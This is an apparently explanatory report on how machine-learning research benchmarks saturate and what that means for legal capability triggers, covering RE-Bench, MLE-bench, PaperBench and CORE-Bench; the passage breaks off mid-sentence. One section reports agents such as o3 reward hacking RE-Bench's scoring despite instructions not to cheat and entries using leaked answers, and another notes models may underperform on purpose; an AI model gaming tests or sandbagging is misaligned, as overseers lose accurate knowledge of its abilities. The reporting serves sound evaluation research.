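# Saturation of machine-learning research benchmarks and the durability of warning triggers based on them

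## What a warning trigger tied to AI research tests is

Machine-learning researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks (here called task suites) with rules for running and scoring them. Some suites consist of pieces of AI research, such as training a small model, speeding up code or reproducing a published paper's results. AI companies have used scores on these suites as a sign of how close AI systems are to doing the work of AI researchers, and a government could attach legal duties to the same scores. But AI systems improve quickly, so every leading system may soon pass a test that every system failed when a legislature adopted it. The rule would then remain in force even though the score was no longer very informative.

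*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI R&D automation" to mean any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, whether that is coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them or analysing the results. Automation ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI systems doing everything. The leading companies have moved some way along this range. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI systems carried out on their own, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

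Governments might want warning of automated AI research because it could create a feedback loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that do more research. Years of progress could then happen in months. Defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered viruses would have less time to catch up, and fewer people would understand how the newest systems were developed. Chan, Winter and their co-authors think such an acceleration is possible rather than certain, since diminishing returns, scarce computing power or tasks that still need humans could each hold it back. They also point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, so automation could advance a long way before anyone outside noticed. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain development before systems capable of automating AI research exist, and that developers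 should therefore have to report capabilities.

A capability trigger is a rule that requires an action once a measured capability passes a set level. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain capability. Such triggers appeal to governments because they don't require a forecast. Experts disagree enormously about when powerful AI will arrive, and a threshold allows a government to decide who will act and how without predicting when, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) observes.

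A hypothetical law might require developers to notify the government when a model reaches 90% on a named suite of 40 tasks. Each task is pass or fail and worth 2.5 percentage points, so the duty begins at 36 passes. This rule leaves a good deal undecided, even though it looks very clear.

### From the tasks to the notice

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has all the measuring parts of such a trigger. It is designed to measure how well AI systems design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its eight tasks come from areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each includes instructions, data and scoring code.

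The test measures an agent, which consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and lets it act. In TasteVal, the model under test only proposes experiments and interprets results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code, so that differences in coding skill don't obscure differences in judgement. The scaffold can greatly affect the score. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. If the 40-task law names a suite but no scaffold, a developer has considerable room to choose whether its model scores above or below 90%.

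Agents' results also vary from run to run, so Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task. Someone has to decide how to combine the runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of the 40 tasks on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its average score is 50%. If the law counts a task as passed when any of six attempts succeeds, the model's chance of passing each task rises to 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%, which puts it well over the threshold.

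The choice of score can matter as much. TasteVal yields two numbers from the same runs. One rescales the final result so that a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best human attempt scores 1:

$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

Here $y$ is the agent's raw result on a task. The other score, efficiency, compares how much computing the human and the agent needed to reach the same result; an agent that needs 20 hours of chip time where the human needed 40 scores 2. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the quality score of leading models has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, while the efficiency score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If both trends held, a model line that had just matched the experts would reach "twice expert level" in three months on efficiency and in more than a year on quality. A lawmaker's choice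 between the two measures, even if made for convenience, would therefore greatly affect when the trigger fires.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling the threshold while the test is still being designed, because a disagreement then does less damage than a dispute over a result already in hand. How high to set it depends on what the trigger is for. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues for a wide gap between the capabilities that a developer must report and those that would halt development. Companies have used similar buffers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes choosing a safety margin, in computing power or in months, and then a test result that indicates a model is still that far from the dangerous level. The 90% in the invented law is likewise the legislature's guess at what a system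 would score on the 40 tasks somewhat before it could do AI research at a level that matters.

The last part of a trigger is its consequence, the mildest of which is a notice. Chan, Winter and their co-authors also consider independent testing before a company uses a system internally, and auditors who work inside the company. They think the stronger duties best suit companies at the frontier of AI research capability or above some meaningful threshold, which they don't specify. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), companies' own frameworks go further and use thresholds to decide when to pause or restrict development. More severe consequences require a more accurate test, because a false alarm that stops a product will probably end in court, while one that leads only to a letter is a nuisance.

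### Which experts, how long, how many tries

A percentage score means little to a legislator without some idea of how people would do on the same tasks. A human baseline provides this by measuring the performance of people whose expertise, time and tools the testers state. "Expert level" means that a system has reached the baseline, but the phrase leaves out how expert those people were, how long they had and what tools they used.

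Changing only the time limit can change whether AI agents or human experts score higher on a test. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that on one suite of research-engineering tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, slightly lower when both had eight, and half as high when both had 32.

The choice of people to compare AI with also matters. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, establishes how long tasks take by hiring skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these contractors to a new hire or a freelancer because they come to each task with little background. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix real problems in a code repository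 as the people who maintained it. The comparison covers only a handful of problems, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Still, the staff whose work a government would be watching are more like the maintainers than the contractors, so an agent that matches a contractor may not yet be able to replace those staff.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two try each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline, whereas a model's figure averages over its runs. The best model they tested, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its average performance beat a baseline selected from the best human attempts. An average run cost $282 and a human attempt cost $9,123, so a laboratory could buy about 32 runs for the price of one human attempt and keep the best. However, the experts were at a disadvantage because they could not use AI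 to design their experiments or interpret the results, and few working researchers now do without it.

The choice of human baseline affects when a trigger fires. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks testers to disclose how long the human participants had and what resources they could use. It warns that badly prepared or poorly motivated participants produce a low baseline and an overstated risk. A threshold taken from that baseline would fire too early, while one based on the best researcher in the field, given a month, would probably fire too late. The 40-task law is open to the same problem even though it doesn't mention humans. Whoever chose 90% over 70% presumably had some human performance in mind, and the number is wrong if those humans had an afternoon for work that needed a week.

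### Saturation, discriminating power and durability

A benchmark is usually called saturated when the best systems score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a statistical test with two conditions. The gap between the leading models must be small enough to be due to chance, and their scores must be close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If the leading models have similar scores but are far from that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. Matching human performance does not count as saturation, because models' scores can still differ above that level.

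On an index that compares the top five models on each benchmark, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was too weak to rule out chance.

For a trigger, discriminating power means how well a score separates systems below the level of concern from systems above it. A suite can rank the five best models perfectly and still lack this power, if all five are harmless and all score over 90%. Conversely, if passing nearly all 40 tasks did require the ability to do AI research, a trigger would be right about every model scoring 97%, even if so many reached that score that the suite was statistically saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself because it can mean that models have mastered the task.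 But a regulator cannot tell from the score alone whether a model has mastered the task or only the test.

Durability is how long a trigger keeps its discriminating power after adoption. The general record is poor. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Legislation usually takes longer than that to amend.

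### Ruling out, raising an alarm, tracking change

How much saturation matters depends on what the score is used for. Suppose four successive models pass 22, 31, 37 and 39 of the 40 tasks (55%, 77.5%, 92.5% and 97.5%).

A developer that wants to rule out a danger may argue that its system is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls an inability argument. The result for the model with 22 passes could support such an argument, but only weakly, since a failed test may only mean that the testers used a poor scaffold or too few attempts, or that the model underperformed on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show only the minimum a system can do. Saturation removes even this weak support, because the models with 37 and 39 passes may be quite unable to automate research, but the suite can no longer help anyone show it.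 Something similar happened at Anthropic in early 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, and that the case for low risk came to rest mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

When a test is used to raise an alarm, a high score is the warning. Anthropic's definition of a capability threshold, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), works this way, since reaching the threshold signals a need for stronger safeguards. High scores are firmer evidence than low ones because a system that has completed a task can certainly complete it, but they don't establish that the system can do research. The scoring method is usually hidden in real research problems, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, the efficiency of one leading model fell from 1.12 times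 the expert figure to 0.54 times, though four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. An alarm also has to come early enough, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that it always will, because the ability that a test detects and the ability that causes harm could emerge at the same time.

In the 40-task law, the third model triggers a warning, as do the fourth and every leading model after that, and the notices all look alike. How bad this is depends on what a notice leads to. If the first one puts a developer under permanent supervision, little is lost when the suite saturates. But the trigger has stopped working if the government expects each notice to help it decide which models to audit.

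The remaining use of these tests is to track change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes that governments follow the share of research-engineering tasks that AI agents complete, as one of several early indicators of rapid progress. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) use biology test data to examine what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

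Saturation undermines tracking first, well before the leading models' scores converge. The four models gain 22.5 points, then 15, then 5. This looks like a slowdown on a chart, but the last model had only three tasks left to gain, so it could be a small improvement on its predecessor or an enormous one. A government watching for research to speed up would see the line flatten just when a speed-up might be under way. Scores without a fixed maximum help only partly. TasteVal's efficiency measure has no upper limit in theory, but once a model passes the experts' best result, a direct comparison with them measures only how quickly it reached that result, not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn had to add AI models as further reference points to extend the scale.

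## Research-engineering tests and how fast scores rose

Two public benchmarks show how quickly scores can approach the maximum. OpenAI released MLE-bench in October 2024, and METR released RE-Bench a month later. RE-Bench consists of a few long research-engineering problems, which METR gave to both agents and recruited experts. MLE-bench reuses 75 past data-science competitions and compares agents with the original entrants.

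### How RE-Bench works

RE-Bench has seven tasks, which METR calls environments. In one, the agent tries to write the fastest kernel it can (a kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip). In another, it trains a language model using only a restricted set of operations. In others, it speeds up a training script, fine-tunes GPT-2 to answer questions, or writes a scaffold that helps a model solve programming-contest problems. A person or an agent can keep improving the result until time runs out.

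RE-Bench tasks need 640 GB of GPU memory, compared with 24 GB for MLE-bench, according to *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026). A regulator repeating a company's RE-Bench result would therefore need a machine with about eight high-end GPUs.

Because each environment has its own unit of measurement, such as seconds or prediction error, METR rescales each raw result $y$ much as TasteVal does. The starting solution that every participant receives scores 0, and a strong reference solution written by a human scores 1:

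$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{start}}}{y_{\text{ref}} - y_{\text{start}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training script takes 300 seconds at the start and the reference solution cuts this to 100. An agent that cuts it to 150 seconds scores (150 − 300)/(100 − 300) = 0.75. One that cuts it to 60 seconds scores 1.2, since scores can go above the reference solution's 1. If the designers instead scored the logarithm of the time, so that each halving counted equally, the same two agents would get 0.63 and 1.46, a much wider gap.

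Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%, so a score of 1 represents a strong expert performance rather than a typical one.

### Why the first results gave different answers

In the first results, from late 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts at two hours but half as high at 32 hours. A plausible reason the experts gained more from the extra time is that people spend the first hours of an unfamiliar problem getting to know it, while an agent starts producing code within minutes and then gets stuck.

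The longer budgets also involved repeated attempts. An agent with 32 hours can make sixteen two-hour attempts, of which only the best counts. Imagine an agent that scores 0.2 on nine attempts out of ten and 0.9 on the tenth. Its expected score from one attempt is 0.27. If it makes $k$ independent attempts and keeps the best, its expected score is

$$0.2 + 0.7\,(1 - 0.9^k)$$

which gives 0.44 for four attempts (eight hours) and 0.77 for sixteen (32 hours). The agent has become no better at the task, but it has had more chances. The experts' 32 hours likewise came from separate attempts, so the comparison doesn't show what one expert could do in four consecutive working days.

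Keeping the best attempt is fair only if the agent can tell which one it is. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes running five of the seven environments, with sixteen two-hour attempts at each. Google used the highest score for four of them. For the fifth, an experiment on how model performance grows with scale, it used the average because the agent cannot see its score while working.

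A law that required a notice when agents "match experts on RE-Bench" would therefore have been triggered in November 2024 under some time budgets but not others, and its drafters might well have left the budget out. Of METR's three budgets (two, eight and 32 hours), the longest seems the best choice, because research projects last far longer than two hours and a company that wants an agent's best work can easily pay for sixteen attempts.

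### What a pass mark does to the score

METR later added RE-Bench to a larger collection of tasks that it uses to estimate time horizons (the length of task that an agent completes half the time). The estimate treats each run as a success or a failure, so METR needed a pass mark for each environment. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it used the average score of the experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. Those experts had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores and so the pass mark.

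If the pass mark for the invented script is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.59 fails, while scores of 0.61 and 1.2 count equally as passes. A small improvement can therefore look large. If one model always scores between 0.50 and 0.58 and its successor always scores between 0.62 and 0.70, the pass rate jumps from 0% to 100%. A large improvement can also be missed, because a model already above the mark could double its score without changing its pass rate.

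Stanford's AIMS lab has published pass/fail results from METR's run logs for 36 models on the environments of Wijk and colleagues. GPT-4o never passed, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, passed about 1% of the time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached 19%, and GPT-5 reached 38% that August. Anthropic's models improved fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, passed 45% of the time, Opus 4.5 passed 62% in November, and Opus 4.6 passed 97% in February 2026, which is consistent with 38 passes in 39 runs. The best pass rate had more than doubled in a little over four months.

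It is hard to tell how much of this rise was due to the pass mark, but results for Google's models give some indication. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had a pass rate of 7% and Gemini 3 Pro 35%, a fivefold increase. On the continuous scale, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models in two environments and about the same in the other three. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs differ in several ways, including the number of attempts, but it suggests that the pass rates alone made the improvement look larger and more general than it was.

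Opus 4.6 also scored well above other models of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same month, passed 25% of the time, and GPT-5.2 passed 35%. The leading models' scores were so far apart that RE-Bench was not saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' statistical definition. But the pass rate could hardly register any improvement on Opus 4.6, whose 97% was still the highest figure in Stanford's table in July 2026. That rate means that nearly every run scored higher than the average expert did in a working day. It doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a threefold one, or show whether the agent would also have won if both had been given 32 hours.

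### MLE-bench and its medals

The competitions in MLE-bench come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, started with 5,673 completed competitions, removed those organised by the community, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They chose 75 and rated the complexity of each by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Twenty-two were low complexity (under two hours), 38 were medium (two to ten hours), and 15 were high (more than ten hours).

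An agent usually has 24 hours and one GPU for each competition. It submits a file of predictions, and the scoring code calculates where they would have placed on the original leaderboard. The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. Kaggle awards bronze or better to the top 40% of teams when fewer than 250 compete, the top 100 teams when 250 to 999 compete, and the top 10% when 1,000 or more compete.

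Kaggle medals are an unusual human baseline. Many good entrants win a bronze medal in one competition, but only nine people had ever won medals in 75 or more, so almost no individual could get a perfect score. Human entrants often had weeks or months, whereas the agents had a day, but the agents could use methods invented after many of the competitions closed. Kaggle often keeps its test data private, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets for many competitions from the public training data. They checked that scores on the new sets were similar to scores on the originals, but no human has taken the test exactly as the agents do.

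At launch, the best combination was o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions, which won medals in 16.9% of attempts. Results depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with a second scaffold and 0.8% with a third. Extra time helped less. With 100 hours, GPT-4o's medal rate rose only to 11.8%.

Extra attempts helped a lot. To estimate the chance of at least one medal in $k$ attempts, Chan and colleagues ran an agent $n$ times on each competition, counted the $c$ runs that won a medal, and averaged the following quantity over all the competitions:

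$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that none of $k$ runs picked at random from the $n$ won a medal. For an agent that wins a medal in two of 16 runs, the formula gives a success rate of 12.5% with one attempt and 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 77%, with eight. Over the whole suite, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one.

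### From 17% to 76%

The leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository shows that, by May 2025, a newer scaffold had raised o1-preview's score from 17% to 22% and another team had reached 31.6% with o3. The first entry above 50% without declared use of leaked answers scored 50.7% on 7 December 2025, 14 months after the 17% result. Only a month later, the best such entry scored 61.3%, and in February 2026 a different system matched it in half the time.

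*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reported 70.7% with the standard 24 hours, which equalled the best result so far, and 76.0% with 48 hours. Its agent lists the problems that might be limiting its performance and runs experiments to test them, whereas earlier agents mostly edited code and kept whatever scored better. Some of the rise since 2024 therefore reflects better scaffolds, and a regulator that tested each new model with a 2024 scaffold would have missed that part of the rise.

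The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 40.9% of the 22 low-complexity competitions on its first pass, and in 77.3% after it had built up a store of reusable skills over several phases of work. A legal threshold of 60% would have fallen between the two results, so the law would have to specify whether an agent may use skills saved from earlier work. Human researchers draw on their earlier work, so barring agents from doing the same would make the test less like the job.

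The time limit seems to matter less for agents than it did for the experts in RE-Bench. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an agent that won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions (72%). It had won medals in 35 of them within four hours. The 72% counts the best of three runs, so it is not comparable with single-run averages such as the 70.7%.

The highest achievable score may be below 100%, so a score of 76% may leave less room for improvement than it appears to. Medals have the same drawback as RE-Bench's pass mark, and in some competitions the medal cut-off is almost out of reach. *MLE-World* (2026) describes an image-recognition contest in which 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0, so an agent that scores 0.99996 gets no medal even though it beats nearly 88% of the entries. Cut-offs can also reverse a ranking. One agent in the study won gold twice as often as another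 (11.8% against 5.9%), yet its average position was about ten percentile points lower. For this reason, *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on average position, and a government tracking progress would do well to use it too.

Most of the remaining room for improvement is in the harder competitions. The system that reached 61.3% in February 2026 won medals in 80% of low-complexity attempts, 58% of medium ones and 42% of high ones. The "lite" version, which consists of the 22 low-complexity competitions and which OpenAI recommends to users who find the full suite too expensive, will therefore probably stop being informative first. An agency with a small testing budget might be tempted to base its rule on that version.

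### Scores that agents did not earn

Some agents have obtained high scores on both suites by reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in the test or its scoring instead of doing the intended work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on METR's other suite of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies roughly three runs in ten. In one environment, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suspects that RE-Bench was more vulnerable because the agents could see how it calculated their scores, though the tasks were also harder. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. The human experts had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had done anything similar.

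METR looked for runs with suspiciously high scores, read them by hand, and excluded those that succeeded by cheating from its reported results. It acknowledges that it may have missed some. The choice of how to count such runs can change a score considerably. Suppose a model makes 42 runs, of which 20 pass honestly, 10 fail and 12 pass by cheating. Its pass rate is 76% if the evaluator accepts every pass, 67% if the evaluator discards the 12 cheating runs, and 48% if the evaluator counts them as failures.

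For a trigger meant to detect ability, it is risky to count runs in which the agent cheated as failures. Such a run doesn't show whether the agent could do the work, so it is closer to missing data than to a failure. The safest course is to fix the weakness that allowed the cheating and repeat the run. Where that is impossible, an evaluator can judge what the agent could have done. Google did this in a separate cybersecurity test, after Gemini 3 Pro solved two challenges by an unintended shortcut. Google's experts concluded that the model could probably have solved them properly, and counted both as solved.

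From the beginning, Chan and colleagues at OpenAI disqualified any attempt whose code closely resembled a published solution and used a language model to search the agents' logs for broken rules. They found no violations in the launch results. To test whether models had memorised the public competitions, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make them hard to recognise. GPT-4o's score barely changed (8.4% against 8.5%), but they gave no guarantee about later models.

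By April 2026, OpenAI had listed four competitions in which the files given to agents reveal information about the correct answers. It postponed repairs until a second version of the suite because changing the tasks would have invalidated the results already on the leaderboard. Until then, OpenAI marks entries whose submitters say their agent used leaked answers. The highest score on the leaderboard, 77.8% in February 2026, carries this mark.

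The four competitions account for 5.3 percentage points of the total, while the marked entry was 16 points ahead of the best unmarked one. Most of its lead must have come from real ability or from flaws that OpenAI had not yet listed. The absence of a mark is also weak evidence, because marking depends on developers noticing what their agents did and admitting it. Such self-reporting may be good enough for a research leaderboard, but a company whose score determined its legal duties would have more reason to keep quiet, or even to leave its agent's genuine failures uncorrected.

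The table below gives the main scores for both suites. For RE-Bench, dates from 2025 onwards are the models' release dates, while all MLE-bench dates are those of the paper or leaderboard entry.

| Date | Suite | System | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | RE-Bench | Best agents, 2 hours | 4 times the experts' score | Experts with 2 hours |
| Nov 2024 | RE-Bench | Best agents, 8 hours | Slightly below the experts' score | Experts with 8 hours |
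| Nov 2024 | RE-Bench | Best agents, 32 hours | Half the experts' score | Experts with 32 hours over several attempts |
| Sept 2025 | RE-Bench, pass/fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | Average expert after 7–9 hours |
| Nov 2025 | RE-Bench, pass/fail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | Same |
| Feb 2026 | RE-Bench, pass/fail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | Same |
| Oct 2024 | MLE-bench | o1-preview with AIDE, 24 hours | 16.9% | Bronze medal or better against the original entrants |
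| May 2025 | MLE-bench | AIRA-dojo with o3, 24 hours | 31.6% | Same |
| Dec 2025 | MLE-bench | Leeroo with Gemini 3 Pro, 24 hours | 50.7% | Same |
| Jan 2026 | MLE-bench | PiEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro, 24 hours | 61.3% | Same |
| Feb 2026 | MLE-bench | Disarray with several models, 24 hours | 77.8% (used leaked answers) | Same |
| Nov 2026 | MLE-bench | Pro² Agent, 24 hours | 70.7% | Same |
| Nov 2026 | MLE-bench | Pro² Agent, 48 hours | 76.0% | Same |

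## Paper-reproduction tests and how fast scores rose

Another way to test research ability is to give an agent a published paper and see whether it can obtain the same results. This is easier than new research because the answer is already known, but it includes much of what researchers do every day: understanding a method, installing software, running experiments and finding out why they fail. The task is much harder without the original code, because the agent has to write the program from a description that usually leaves things out, instead of getting someone else's program to run and reading off the results.

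CORE-Bench, from researchers at Princeton, measures how well agents rerun existing code, and OpenAI's PaperBench measures how well they rebuild a paper's results from the paper alone. Agents reached the ceiling of CORE-Bench's hardest level within 15 months. On PaperBench, recent scores above 90% come from an easier version in which evaluators never run the agent's code.

### How PaperBench gives partial credit

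*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on reproducing 20 of the papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, singled out for presentation in 2024. The agent receives a paper with some clarifications from its authors, and must write code and a script that runs the experiments. It may use the web but not the authors' code (ten of 646 runs broke this rule and scored zero). The evaluators then run the script on a fresh machine, which makes it easier to distinguish real results from numbers that the agent typed into a file.

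For each paper, OpenAI and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric, which the agent doesn't see. The rubric is a tree that divides the paper's contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these lowest-level requirements. Each is pass or fail, and concerns whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether the result matches the paper. Every item in the tree has a weight $w_i$ for its importance, and the score of a larger item is the weighted average of the scores $s_i$ of the items below it:

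$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A hypothetical paper has two contributions, a new training method (weight 3) and a comparison with an older method (weight 1). Each has three requirements: correct code (weight 1), a completed run (weight 1) and a matching result (weight 2). An agent writes correct code for both, but the training method runs and gives the wrong number, and the comparison crashes. The training method scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and the comparison scores 1/4 = 0.25, so the agent scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or about 44%, on the paper without reproducing either result.

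Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. OpenAI therefore uses a language model, o3-mini, as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. On attempts that people had also graded, its accuracy was 83%. Errors of this size can distort scores near the top of the scale. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 17% of requirements, whether or not the agent met them. If all requirements have equal weight, an attempt that really meets a share $p$ of them will score on average

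$$0.83p + 0.17(1 - p)$$

so perfect work gets 83% and worthless work gets 17%. A more accurate judge would raise the scores of the best agents even if their work stayed the same.

### From 21% to 93%, on an easier version

When PaperBench launched in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in the main set-up, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the four other models scored 6% or less. Most models often stopped early, either declaring the work finished when it wasn't or meeting a problem they couldn't solve. OpenAI then tried a scaffold that kept agents working until time ran out. With it, o1 rose to 24.4% and overtook Claude, which fell to 16.1%.

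For a human baseline, OpenAI recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one, and let them use AI assistants. It collected three attempts at each of four papers and continued only the best one after the first week. On the three papers where the best attempt lasted 48 hours, humans averaged 41.4% and o1 averaged 26.6%. As on RE-Bench, o1 led at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour but improved little afterwards, and the humans moved ahead after about 24 hours.

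The baseline is very uncertain because it comes from three attempts, but it suggests that expert performance on PaperBench is far below 100%. If a legislature set a threshold of 90% to represent expert performance, it would be requiring more than twice the score these experts achieved in 48 hours.

Running o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, not including grading, so OpenAI also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev. In this version, the judge reads the agent's code and grades only the requirements about correct code. The agent in the invented example would score 100% on it. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test, and Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between its scores on the two versions (0.48, where 1 would be perfect).

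In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published the newest Code-Dev scores: 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Code-Dev scores had more than doubled in 16 months, from o1's 43.4%, although Qwen used a different judge and scaffold. The ranking of the leading models is not very reliable. Qwen3.8-Max is four points ahead of Fable 5 on this test but 12 points behind it on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs in the same table.

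Developers have kept reporting PaperBench results, but on reduced versions of the test. In November 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on ten of the 20 papers, chosen because they need little external data, and a month later it did the same with GPT-5.2-Codex. Each model scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model. Neither these results nor Qwen's can be compared directly with the 21.0% from April 2025, so a government that had adopted the full test at launch would have had trouble tracking progress from company publications.

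A trigger set at 90% on Code-Dev would have fired for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI had earlier defined as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. The alarm could still have been justified, since OpenAI was judging its own product and a warning is supposed to come early. But writing plausible code for a paper is easier than doing a research engineer's job.

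Partial credit can also hide how rarely agents finish. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) applies a similar rubric to 93 papers in other sciences, such as photonics and chemistry, where agents have to operate specialised simulation software. The ten agents tested, including one running GPT-6 Astra, had average scores from 28% to 59%. But the best agent scored above 90% on only 13 papers, and there were 71 papers on which no agent scored that high. If the same holds in machine learning, a rule based on the average score would fire much earlier than one based on the number of papers fully reproduced.

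### CORE-Bench reaches its ceiling

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit code in a form that others can run. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and a file of instructions. It must install the necessary software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a neural network's accuracy after ten rounds of training. It passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

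Half of the papers were for developing agents and half for testing them, so the test has 45 tasks, each worth 2.2 percentage points. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times, used the results to predict a range for another run, and accepted any numerical answer within that range.

CORE-Bench's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, passed 21% of the tasks with GPT-4o in September 2024. Princeton's leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard* shows 38% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 51% for Opus 4.1, released that August. Opus 4.5, released in November, scored only 42% with CORE-Agent, which looked like a decline.

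About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent the Princeton team a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With it, Opus 4.5 scored 78%. The team then checked the grading by hand, accepted the model's answers on eight tasks affected by grading problems, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%, with two failures left. The team declared the test solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted on 3 December 2025.

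Opus 4.5's score had therefore risen by 53 points in little more than a week, although the model itself had not changed. About 36 points came from the scaffold and 18 from the grading. If a law had set its threshold at 90% and relied on the automatic score, Opus 4.5 would have stayed below it even with the better scaffold. A regulator could not have solved the problem by requiring Claude Code from the start, because Opus 4.1 had scored lower with Claude Code (42%) than with CORE-Agent (51%).

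### Faults that weaker agents never reached

The grading errors turned out to be part of a larger problem. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched the logs of the best agents with a language-model tool that flags suspicious steps, then read the flagged runs and all the failures themselves. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks:

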